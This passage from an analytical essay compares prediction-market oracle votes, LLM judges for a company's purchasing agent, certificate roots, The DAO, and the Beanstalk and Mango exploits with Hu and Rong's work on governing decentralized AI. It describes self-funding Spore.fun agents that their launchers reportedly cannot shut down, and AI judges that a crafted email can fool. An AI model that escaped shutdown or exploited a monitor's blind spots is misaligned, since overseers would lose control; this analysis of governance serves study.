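2. Others have a set period, between two hours and two days, to dispute it.
3. If nobody does, the system accepts the answer.
4. If a dispute goes to a vote, holders of UMA's token decide the answer, and each holder's vote counts in proportion to the tokens they have staked.
5. Voters first publish commitments to their votes and later reveal them. Those on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens.

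Most answers never reach a vote. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes across 159,447 proposals on Polymarket, or about 1 per cent. For the rest, the blockchain shows only that nobody objected in time, which could mean that everyone agreed or that nobody looked.

When token holders vote, the blockchain certifies how many tokens backed each answer. Commitments keep early votes secret, so small holders can't simply copy large ones. They also stop voters from changing their votes, but they can't make anyone reveal a vote. After the dispute over Zelenskyy's suit, described below, Polymarket Guide's *Community Reaction* reported that one large holder had voted from three wallets, each with around 2 million tokens, but revealed only one vote. Some people suspected that the holder had voted both ways and revealed whichever vote matched the emerging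 majority, though nobody proved it.

*SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) reports that five wallets controlled 45.6 per cent of UMA's votes, and the top 13 controlled more than 65 per cent, enough to decide a vote. The survey supports drawing smaller panels and replacing them with larger ones on appeal. Kleros, another blockchain court, does roughly this, drawing jurors at random from people who have staked its token and sending each appeal to a jury about twice as large.

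Larger juries make it harder for a minority to take control. A group with 40 per cent of the tokens has a 35 per cent chance of holding a majority on a jury of three, but only a 21 per cent chance on a jury of fifteen. Larger juries also make a wrong verdict more likely when most token holders share a mistake. If 60 per cent of them misread a rule in the same way, the chance of a wrong verdict is 65 per cent with three jurors and 79 per cent with fifteen.

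### Zelenskyy's suit

In February 2025, a reporter at the White House asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, why he wasn't wearing a suit. He replied that he would wear a *kostyum* after the war. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* points out that the Ukrainian word can mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit as well as a suit. Polymarket soon let users bet on when he would wear a suit.

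The market that caused the trouble covered 22 May to 30 June. Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces its rule, under which "Yes" would win if Zelenskyy was "photographed or videotaped" in a suit during that period. The decision would be based on "a consensus of credible reporting". The rule required the images to be authentic but didn't define a suit.

On 24 June, Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and trousers that appeared to be cut from the same fabric, according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*. Several headlines called the outfit a suit. He had worn the same outfit in Berlin on 28 May, when there was little press coverage and UMA had decided that a similar outfit didn't count.

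Three disputes followed, and Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the share of voting tokens behind each answer:

| Dispute | Yes | No suit yet | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 7.26% | 92.74% | – | – |
| 30 June | 6.00% | 93.76% | 0.24% | – |
| 4 July | 5.44% | 1.30% | 93.25% | 0.02% |

The market closed at "No" on 8 July, after users had traded about $242 million, or $275 million according to the data site Struct. More than 57 per cent of the trading took place in the last six days, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. By then, what Zelenskyy had worn was already documented, and people were mostly betting on how the dispute would end.

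The losing bettors objected that the rule depended on what credible reporters called the outfit, and that the voters had ignored those reporters. They also accused large token holders of betting on the market and then voting for their own side. All UMA tokens were worth only $95 million, far less than the trading volume, so critics thought buying enough votes to win a bet might be profitable. That comparison exaggerates the danger, because volume counts the same money each time it changes hands. The Defiant found no proof of manipulation, and UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur called the accusations meritless.

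The voters also had a reasonable case. They treated the same outfit the same way twice, as a court following precedent would. A menswear expert quoted by The Defiant thought the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people wouldn't think of it as one. But the rule made press coverage the test, and the coverage had changed since May, so the same clothes could properly have led to a different answer in June.

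### What a vote by stake measures

DL News says UMA's token holders settle questions of fact, but in this case everyone could see what Zelenskyy was wearing. The argument was about what "suit" meant and whose usage counted.

The penalty for losing makes voters think about each other as well as the question. Suppose a voter gains *g* if she sides with the majority and loses *l* if she doesn't, and thinks that "No" will win with probability *q*. Her expected gain from voting "No" is *qg* − (1 − *q*)*l*, and from voting "Yes" it is (1 − *q*)*g* − *ql*. The difference is

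(2*q* − 1)(*g* + *l*),

which is positive whenever *q* is more than one half. If she cares only about her tokens, she should vote "No" whenever she expects others to, even if she thinks the outfit was a suit.

This works well when the truth is obvious, because everyone expects everyone else to choose it. When the meaning of a word is unclear, voters may instead coordinate on an earlier ruling or on what they think the largest holders want. The 93 per cent majority is therefore weak evidence that 93 per cent of voters, let alone of people, thought the outfit wasn't a suit. Large holders have one reason to vote honestly, because a reputation for rigged votes would reduce the value of their tokens.

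Traders make the same calculation. Cryptonewz (2025) quotes one who admitted to betting on how UMA would rule instead of on the facts. Shares in "Yes" never rose above 20 cents in the final days, but that price reflects how traders expected the voters to rule rather than their own opinions of the jacket.

The wording can also change while a market is open. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by market creators. Most came before anyone had proposed an answer, but some came later. In a dispute over whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin by 31 May, Polymarket added a note on 1 June saying that confirmation after the deadline didn't count. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, supporters of "Yes" argued that a company filing showed the sale had happened in time, but UMA's voters chose "No".

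The Leeds company could ask token holders to vote on whether its agent had authority to buy the mops, and nobody could later alter the result. But authority depends on what the company meant and how a reasonable agent would have understood it. The token holders are strangers who are paid for agreeing with each other, and they have no special knowledge of either. If the company and supplier D had agreed to accept the result, the vote could settle who pays the £40, but it would not establish whether the agent had authority.

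### The case for a certified judge

A certificate at least lets the company identify the model judging its orders, which it may not be able to do otherwise. Qin and colleagues put 24 questions about proper conduct to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, three times each, and both models gave the approved answer every time, so swapping one for the other would not have changed any answers. A commitment to the model's weights, together with a proof, would have revealed the swap.

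A fixed model can also be more consistent than a group of voters. Wen and colleagues gave five AI models 259 disputed Polymarket questions that UMA had already settled, and asked each model every question three times. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 249 of them. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA most often, in 232 cases (89.6 per cent). This measures only agreement with the voters, so a model that matched a bad ruling would get credit for it. The researchers told the models to use only information from before each vote, but the models may already have learned the outcomes.

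A model can also be consistent without being accurate. OpenAI's gpt-4o-search-preview was more consistent than GPT-4o but agreed with UMA less often (71 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent). A consistent judge also repeats its mistakes, so a stranger who finds an email that fools it can send the same email again.

But the company can use that consistency to investigate. It can give the same model the gift card file again with the delivery address changed to the Leeds office, and see whether the verdict changes. It can't run the same test on a manager who already knows the outcome, because that manager can't judge the case afresh.

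Finally, a certificate makes an appeal easier because it gives a fixed record of what the first judge saw and decided. If the model refuses the mops, an employee can show the manager that the file never mentioned the burst pipe. The company could try to predict which rules will need appeals, but Wen and colleagues found such predictions hard. They gave models only the wording and dates of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes. The best model classified 57 per cent of them correctly, when guessing would get 50. They infer that unclear wording isn't decisive, but the models may be bad at spotting it, and the suit dispute depended on the meaning of one undefined word.

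Appeals mostly correct wrongful refusals, because an employee who is waiting for mops has a reason to complain. When the judge wrongly accepts an order for gift cards, neither the agent nor the stranger who receives them will appeal. Random checks would rarely find such errors. In the earlier example, about one in every 99,000 actions the judge accepts is a violation, so checking 1,000 of them would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. The company is more likely to find out when someone in accounts questions the £900 gift card purchase.

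## Who decides when the code accepts an act that the rule forbids

If the model judge wrongly refuses the mops, the Leeds manager can overrule it. The purchasing server accepts her decision because the finance director's key signed a certificate for her key, and the company's root key signed one for his. These signatures show that the holder of each key vouched for the next, but they don't show that the people at the top had these powers to give, which is the last of the five conditions for inferring authority from a passed check.

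### Where a chain of credentials ends

No key stands above the root key, so its certificate is usually *self-signed*. It contains the root public key *pk* and a signature σ that the server checks with *pk* itself:

Verify(*pk*, "*pk* is the Leeds company's root key", σ) = accept.

Anyone can pass this test by generating a key pair, writing the same sentence about their own public key and signing it. The server rejects a stranger's certificate only because an administrator installed the company's key instead of the stranger's. The company could have another key sign the root, but that key would then be the new root and have the same problem. Dividing the root key among three directors guards against misuse by one of them, but somebody still has to choose the directors.

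Web browsers rely on roots too. Each comes with a list of root keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites. In 2011 intruders broke into a Dutch authority called DigiNotar and issued certificates for Google and other sites. The signatures were valid, so browsers accepted the certificates. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists because they no longer trusted the company, a decision they could not have reached by checking signatures. DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks.

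Hart described the legal equivalent in *The Concept of Law*. A by-law of Oxfordshire County Council is valid if a minister's order gave the council power to make it. The order is valid if a statute gave the minister power to make it, and the statute is valid because Parliament enacted it. But no further law establishes the rule that what Parliament enacts is law. Hart called this rule, which officials use to identify the law, the *rule of recognition*. He thought it was neither valid nor invalid, and compared asking whether it was valid to asking whether the metre bar in Paris, then the standard for every measurement in metres, was itself correct. In his view, the rule existed because judges and other officials followed it.

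The finance director's power rests on a legal chain as well as a chain of keys. The board appointed him under the company's articles, which have effect under an Act of Parliament. A thief with the root key could certify himself as finance director, and the server would accept his instructions even though no court would recognise his authority.

A rule of recognition can also be unclear in borderline cases, whereas a root key either verifies a signature or doesn't. Hart observed that when a court settles a new question about its own fundamental powers, other officials may accept its authority to do so only after the decision.

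### What a hashed constitution proves

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character and conduct it wants them to have. Anthropic says the constitution overrides its other guidelines where they conflict.

Suppose Anthropic signed the digest of the constitution and an independent service recorded the date. Anyone could then check that a copy exactly matched the text Anthropic had adopted. Anthropic also couldn't amend the text and claim that it had always read that way, which is useful because the same company writes the constitution, amends it and trains the models.

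The digest would not show how anyone interprets the text. In the constitution, Anthropic relies mostly on judgement instead of fixed rules. Where a passage is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, taking into account Anthropic's explanations, its views about particular cases and its broader intentions. Much of that material is outside the hashed file, so Anthropic could change its mind about a particular case, and therefore what a passage requires, without changing the digest. Correcting a spelling mistake would change the digest even though every requirement stayed the same.

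The digest also wouldn't show that a model follows the constitution. Anthropic acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not match the document in every respect. Anthropic could sign a statement pairing the constitution's digest with a commitment to a model's weights, and a proof of inference could then show a customer that a reply came from that model. But the link between the constitution and the model would still be Anthropic's own claim. Even a proof that the training run had used the text wouldn't show what the model had learned from it, so someone would still have to test how the model behaves.

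### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Its organisers stated in the terms that the code set out the whole arrangement and that no other document could add to it. In spring 2016 investors paid in about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $150 million. On 17 June someone used a flaw in the code to withdraw about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. The contract accepted every withdrawal. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker said the ether was rightfully his.

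The attacker had a case under the organisers' own terms, but most of Ethereum's users rejected it. The fund's code kept the withdrawn ether in a separate contract for several weeks, which gave developers time to write new software. On 20 July most of the network switched to that software, which moved the fund's ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it. The earlier transactions stayed on the record, but the attacker had not signed the transfer that undid them, and nothing in the fund's code provided for it. Some users objected and kept running the old software, and the attacker's withdrawal still stands on their ledger, now called Ethereum Classic.

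An informal vote weighted by holdings had gone 87 per cent in favour of the change, but the voters held only about one-twentieth of all ether. No rule made the vote binding. Like the court in Hart's example, the users who made the change had authority to do so mainly because enough people accepted it afterwards.

Few victims can expect a reversal like this. The DAO held a large share of all ether, and the attacker couldn't yet spend the stolen ether. After the Bybit theft in 2025, which was much larger in dollars, some people called for a similar reversal, but the thieves had already moved the money, and Ethereum's developers rejected the idea. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also investigated The DAO and concluded in 2017 that its tokens were securities, but took no enforcement action.

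### Beanstalk's borrowed majority

Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project on Ethereum, let users change its code by voting, with votes based on their deposits. A two-thirds majority could pass an emergency change one day after someone proposed it. On 17 April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in *flash loans*, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction. The attacker deposited the money, used the resulting votes to pass a proposal submitted the day before, took Beanstalk's assets and repaid the loans. The project lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $76 million.

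If existing deposits carry V votes and an attacker borrows enough for *b* more, the attacker's share is *b*/(V + *b*). This reaches two-thirds when *b* = 2V, so anyone who can borrow twice what everybody else has deposited can pass any proposal. Beanstalk's contract counted the votes correctly. Beanstalk gave depositors votes because they would share in the project's future, but the code checked only how much they had deposited at that moment.

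A programmer can fix part of this by making the contract count only deposits made before a proposal appeared. Money borrowed for a single transaction would then carry no votes, but someone could still build up a two-thirds stake over a month and do the same thing. The one-day wait was meant to let people object, but nobody recognised the danger in time.

Beanstalk relaunched in August 2022 with a group of keyholders who carried out changes after an off-chain vote. They could refuse to execute a proposal that would rob the project, while the old contract had no way to block one. But members had to trust the keyholders.

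### "The code allowed it" as a defence

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million in cryptocurrency from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts. He traded with himself to push up the price of Mango's token, MNGO, then borrowed against the inflated value of his holdings. He called this a legal trading strategy. Mango's token holders soon approved a deal in which he returned about $67 million and they agreed not to pursue him. The company behind Mango later sued him, claiming he had obtained the deal by duress.

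A jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions in May 2025 and acquitted him of wire fraud. The judge vacated the commodities convictions because prosecutors had tried those charges in the wrong district. The acquittal is more relevant to smart contracts. Wire fraud requires a *material misrepresentation*, roughly a false statement that could influence the victim's decision, and the judge found no evidence of one.

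Much of the dispute is about a button marked "borrow". According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge noted that Mango had no terms of service and didn't require users to promise repayment. The button could just as well have read "access collateral". The platform measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had made no false statement about it. Prosecutors appealed, arguing in a brief filed on 22 December 2025 that "borrow" plainly implies an intention to repay. Under Mango's user guide, borrowers had to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid the loan. The prosecutors also compared Mango's code to the programs banks use to approve loans, and pointed out that people could pause the code, as they did after Eisenberg's trades.

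The prosecutors seem right about the word. A user guide is good evidence of what a program is for, and Grimmelmann's cash machine example shows that nobody can call a payout a bug without some idea of what the machine is for. It's harder to show that pressing the button made a false statement to anyone.

The second prosecution concerned Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who took about $25 million in April 2023 from automated traders on Ethereum. The traders' software looked for other people's pending purchases, bought just before them to raise the price, and sold just after. The brothers ran a validator, one of the computers that propose new blocks of transactions. They set out bait transactions, exploited a software vulnerability to see the traders' private orders, and substituted transactions that caused the traders large losses.

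The jury deadlocked in November 2025 after three days of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers, again for lack of a material misrepresentation. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains her reasoning that the bait transactions contained no promise to the traders and went through within a minute.

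The brothers had also signed the header of an invalid block. The signature was genuine, but it couldn't establish what they had promised by signing, and the parties disagreed about that. Prosecutors said the brothers had promised to publish a valid block. Clarke found that prosecutors hadn't ruled out another meaning, in which the validator undertakes to propose the block or pay a penalty.

The government can still appeal Eisenberg's acquittal because a higher court could restore the jury's verdict. The brothers' jury reached no verdict, and in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) the Supreme Court held that the government can't appeal when a judge acquits after a jury deadlocks, so their acquittal is almost certainly final. Clarke relied on Subramanian's ruling in Eisenberg's case, so a reversal there would weaken her reasoning for later defendants without affecting the brothers.

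Neither judge held that whatever the code permits is lawful. Despite its title, Protos' *Code is Law* quotes Clarke as leaving open whether the brothers' behaviour was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes." Steptoe thinks clearer exchange rules or binding terms of use might have brought the facts closer to those of traditional market cases, in which judges have found misrepresentation. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), Subramanian considered what Mango's code allowed only when judging conduct on Mango itself. He judged the alleged manipulation of MNGO prices on other platforms by its effect on the wider market.

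The defence is even weaker for someone who acts on another's behalf. Eisenberg and the brothers were strangers to the people who lost money, and no terms of use bound them. A human buyer for the Leeds company owes it a duty to stay within his authority, and he breaches that duty by splitting the desk order, even if he says nothing false. An AI agent can't owe this duty, but the company can require the agent's supplier to accept an equivalent one by contract.

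### Rules that regulate and rules that define

A duty is useful only if somebody can enforce it, and Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, consider AI systems on which nobody can enforce one. A developer can take a model whose weights are public, run it on computers rented from strangers, and give it a cryptocurrency wallet with its own keys. They find that control can disperse at six layers: the model's weights, its training, the computers that run it, the software that directs it, its identity and its ownership. If control is partly dispersed at several of these layers, the system can become impossible to govern through any single intervention.

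Hu and Rong distinguish an *accountability gap*, in which nobody can identify a person responsible for the system, from an *incapacitation gap*, in which the authorities can find that person but can't stop the system by acting against them. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but its smart contracts kept running. Their AI example is Spore.fun, whose agents issue their own tokens, pay for their own computing and have produced five generations of offspring. They say that even the people who launched it can't shut the agents down.

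Laws and company policies work by telling someone what to do. Hu and Rong argue that this succeeds only if there is someone to instruct, a way to detect disobedience, an authority with jurisdiction, and a connection between the instructed person's obedience and what the system does. They recommend building constraints into the protocols that AI agents use, because these constraints work even if the agent doesn't understand or obey anything.

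Hu and Rong explain the difference between a law and a protocol with a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. A *regulative* rule governs an activity that could exist without it. For example, people could drive without a rule about which side of the road to use. A *constitutive* rule defines what counts as an act. Without the rules of chess, people could push pieces around a board but nobody could give checkmate. Hu and Rong consider a data protection law regulative, because companies can break it and then face a fine, and a protocol constitutive, because a transaction that breaks its rules never takes effect. In Hohfeld's terms, the law imposes a duty, while the protocol withholds the power to make such a transaction take effect.

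Two draft Ethereum standards illustrate the idea. ERC-8004 defines public registries where agents can establish an identity and a reputation. Other agents can't use these registries to find an agent that hasn't registered. ERC-8183 holds a payment until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the work. Hu and Rong acknowledge that neither standard is mature or widely used.

The comparison with chess has limits, because an agent that one protocol rejects can often make the same payment through another, whereas a player who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess. Hu and Rong accept that the two standards govern only agents that use them, and that agents may move to more permissive blockchains. ERC-8183 also depends on an evaluator, who may misjudge the work.

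Hu and Rong also understate the law's effect on Tornado Cash. They write that punishment and sanctions "had no causal purchase on the running code." Although the code kept running, research they cite found that sanctions sharply reduced the service's transactions because intermediaries complied.

### Four conditions for governing by protocol

Hu and Rong don't claim that protocols remove the need for institutions. Someone has to design the protocol, maintain the blockchain and certify the hardware, and those people gain a lot of power. Governments can still address these people, even when nobody can address the agents. Hu and Rong set four conditions for this power to be defensible. The last column applies them to the cases above.

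| Condition | What it requires | A case that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The designers have proper authority to decide what others can do | Holders of about one-twentieth of ether voted on The DAO refund |
| Contestability | People can challenge the protocol and change it | Nobody can revise Tornado Cash's core contracts |
| Transparency | People can understand the protocol's values and trade-offs, as well as read its code | Beanstalk's fatal proposal was public for a day, but nobody saw the danger in time |
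| Non-domination | Nobody can use control of the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others | One borrower outvoted all of Beanstalk's depositors |

Ordinary building rules are legitimate because an elected government authorised them. Hu and Rong see votes by token holders as one possible substitute, though these votes favour the wealthy, attract few voters and exclude people who hold no tokens. They suggest making protocols contestable through upgrade procedures, splits like Ethereum's, and clauses that end a rule unless somebody renews it.

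The conditions can conflict. Contestability requires that somebody be able to change the code, and Beanstalk's attacker used that ability to dominate everyone else. Making the code impossible to change would have prevented the attack, but the project would then have had no means to correct its mistakes. Hu and Rong say that no existing proposal satisfies all four conditions. A contract can't test whether they are met. It can count votes, but people have to judge whether the voters were entitled to decide the question.

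### Keeping courts, exceptions and later approval

Hu and Rong compare a protocol to the barrier down the middle of a motorway, which works whatever the driver intends. The barrier also stops an ambulance that needs to turn round. A police officer can wave the ambulance through a gap, and a court can excuse its driver afterwards.

A court can also repair a loss without changing the record for everyone. To undo the DAO withdrawal, Ethereum's users had to persuade most of a worldwide network to adopt new software, and the network split. A court order to repay would have bound only the attacker and left other people's ledgers unchanged. But nobody could serve an order on an unidentified attacker, so Hu and Rong's argument is strongest in such cases.

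Later approval works badly with rules that make an act invalid. If the server rejects the order for mops on Saturday, then by Monday the manager has no purchase to ratify and the floor is ruined. The company can let small emergency orders through and have her review them afterwards. For larger orders, the server could reserve the goods and hold the payment until she decides. Both arrangements are protocols, but they leave the final decision to a person who may have new information.

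Courts also have serious weaknesses. The brothers were acquitted three and a half years after the trades, without a decision on whether they had behaved wrongly. Eisenberg's trades were in 2022, and prosecutors were still fighting his acquittal at the end of 2025. Even a victim who wins can collect damages only if the defendant has money. The FBI attributes the Bybit theft to North Korea, so a check that blocked the transfer would have been worth far more to Bybit than a claim for damages.

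Unlike in the situation Hu and Rong describe, the Leeds company knows who supplied its agent and who operates it, and it can switch the agent off. It can therefore choose between the two methods for each rule.

### Choosing between an invalid act and a duty

For any kind of act that a check can recognise, let *p* be the share of such acts that are improper and L the average loss from an improper one. Let *r* be the share of that loss that the company can recover afterwards, and B the average cost of blocking a proper act. Blocking is cheaper when

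*p*(1 − *r*)L > (1 − *p*)B.

Suppose one in ten payments to bank accounts that the company has never paid before is fraudulent, the average fraud costs £5,000, none of it is recoverable, and blocking a genuine payment causes a day's delay worth £20. Allowing such a payment then costs £500 on average and blocking it costs £18, so the server should refuse these payments until someone confirms the account.

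The same comparison applies to orders of up to £50 from an unlisted supplier when A, B and C are closed. Suppose one in five is improper, each improper order costs £50, the company can recover half of that by returning the goods, and blocking a proper order causes £100 of damage. The left side is then £5 and the right side is £80, so the company should allow these orders and deal with the improper ones later.

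These figures are invented, and a real company would have to estimate its own. It would also have to revise them, because a stranger who learns that the server allows small emergency orders will start requesting them, which raises *p*.

The comparison assumes that the check can recognise the acts in question. For some of the company's rules it can't.

| Rule | Better form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
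| Spend at most £5,000 a month | Make further orders invalid | A shared record can keep the exact total |
| Only the finance director may change the supplier list | Make other changes invalid | The server can check his key, and a false supplier could do lasting damage |
| Buy only from A, B and C | Make other orders invalid, with an emergency route | The list is exact, but it can fail in a flood |
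| Don't split a purchase to avoid the manager | Duty, supported by a daily total | The total catches some splits, but four orders may be four purchases |
| Buy only what the Leeds office needs | Duty | Need depends on circumstances and on what the company meant |
| Use price lists only for purchasing | Duty | The agent reads the same data for proper and improper purposes |
| Change the supplier list only in the company's interest | Duty | A signature shows which key approved the change, but not the reason |

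The company has to decide in advance who answers for a breach of each duty. Its contract could make the agent's supplier pay for certain losses, such as those from orders placed on a stranger's instructions, and leave the company to bear the rest. The company also needs logs good enough to show what happened, and a manager with time to read them.

The second and last rules in the table apply to the same signature. If the finance director adds his brother's firm to the list of suppliers, the server will accept the change even if making it breaches his duty.
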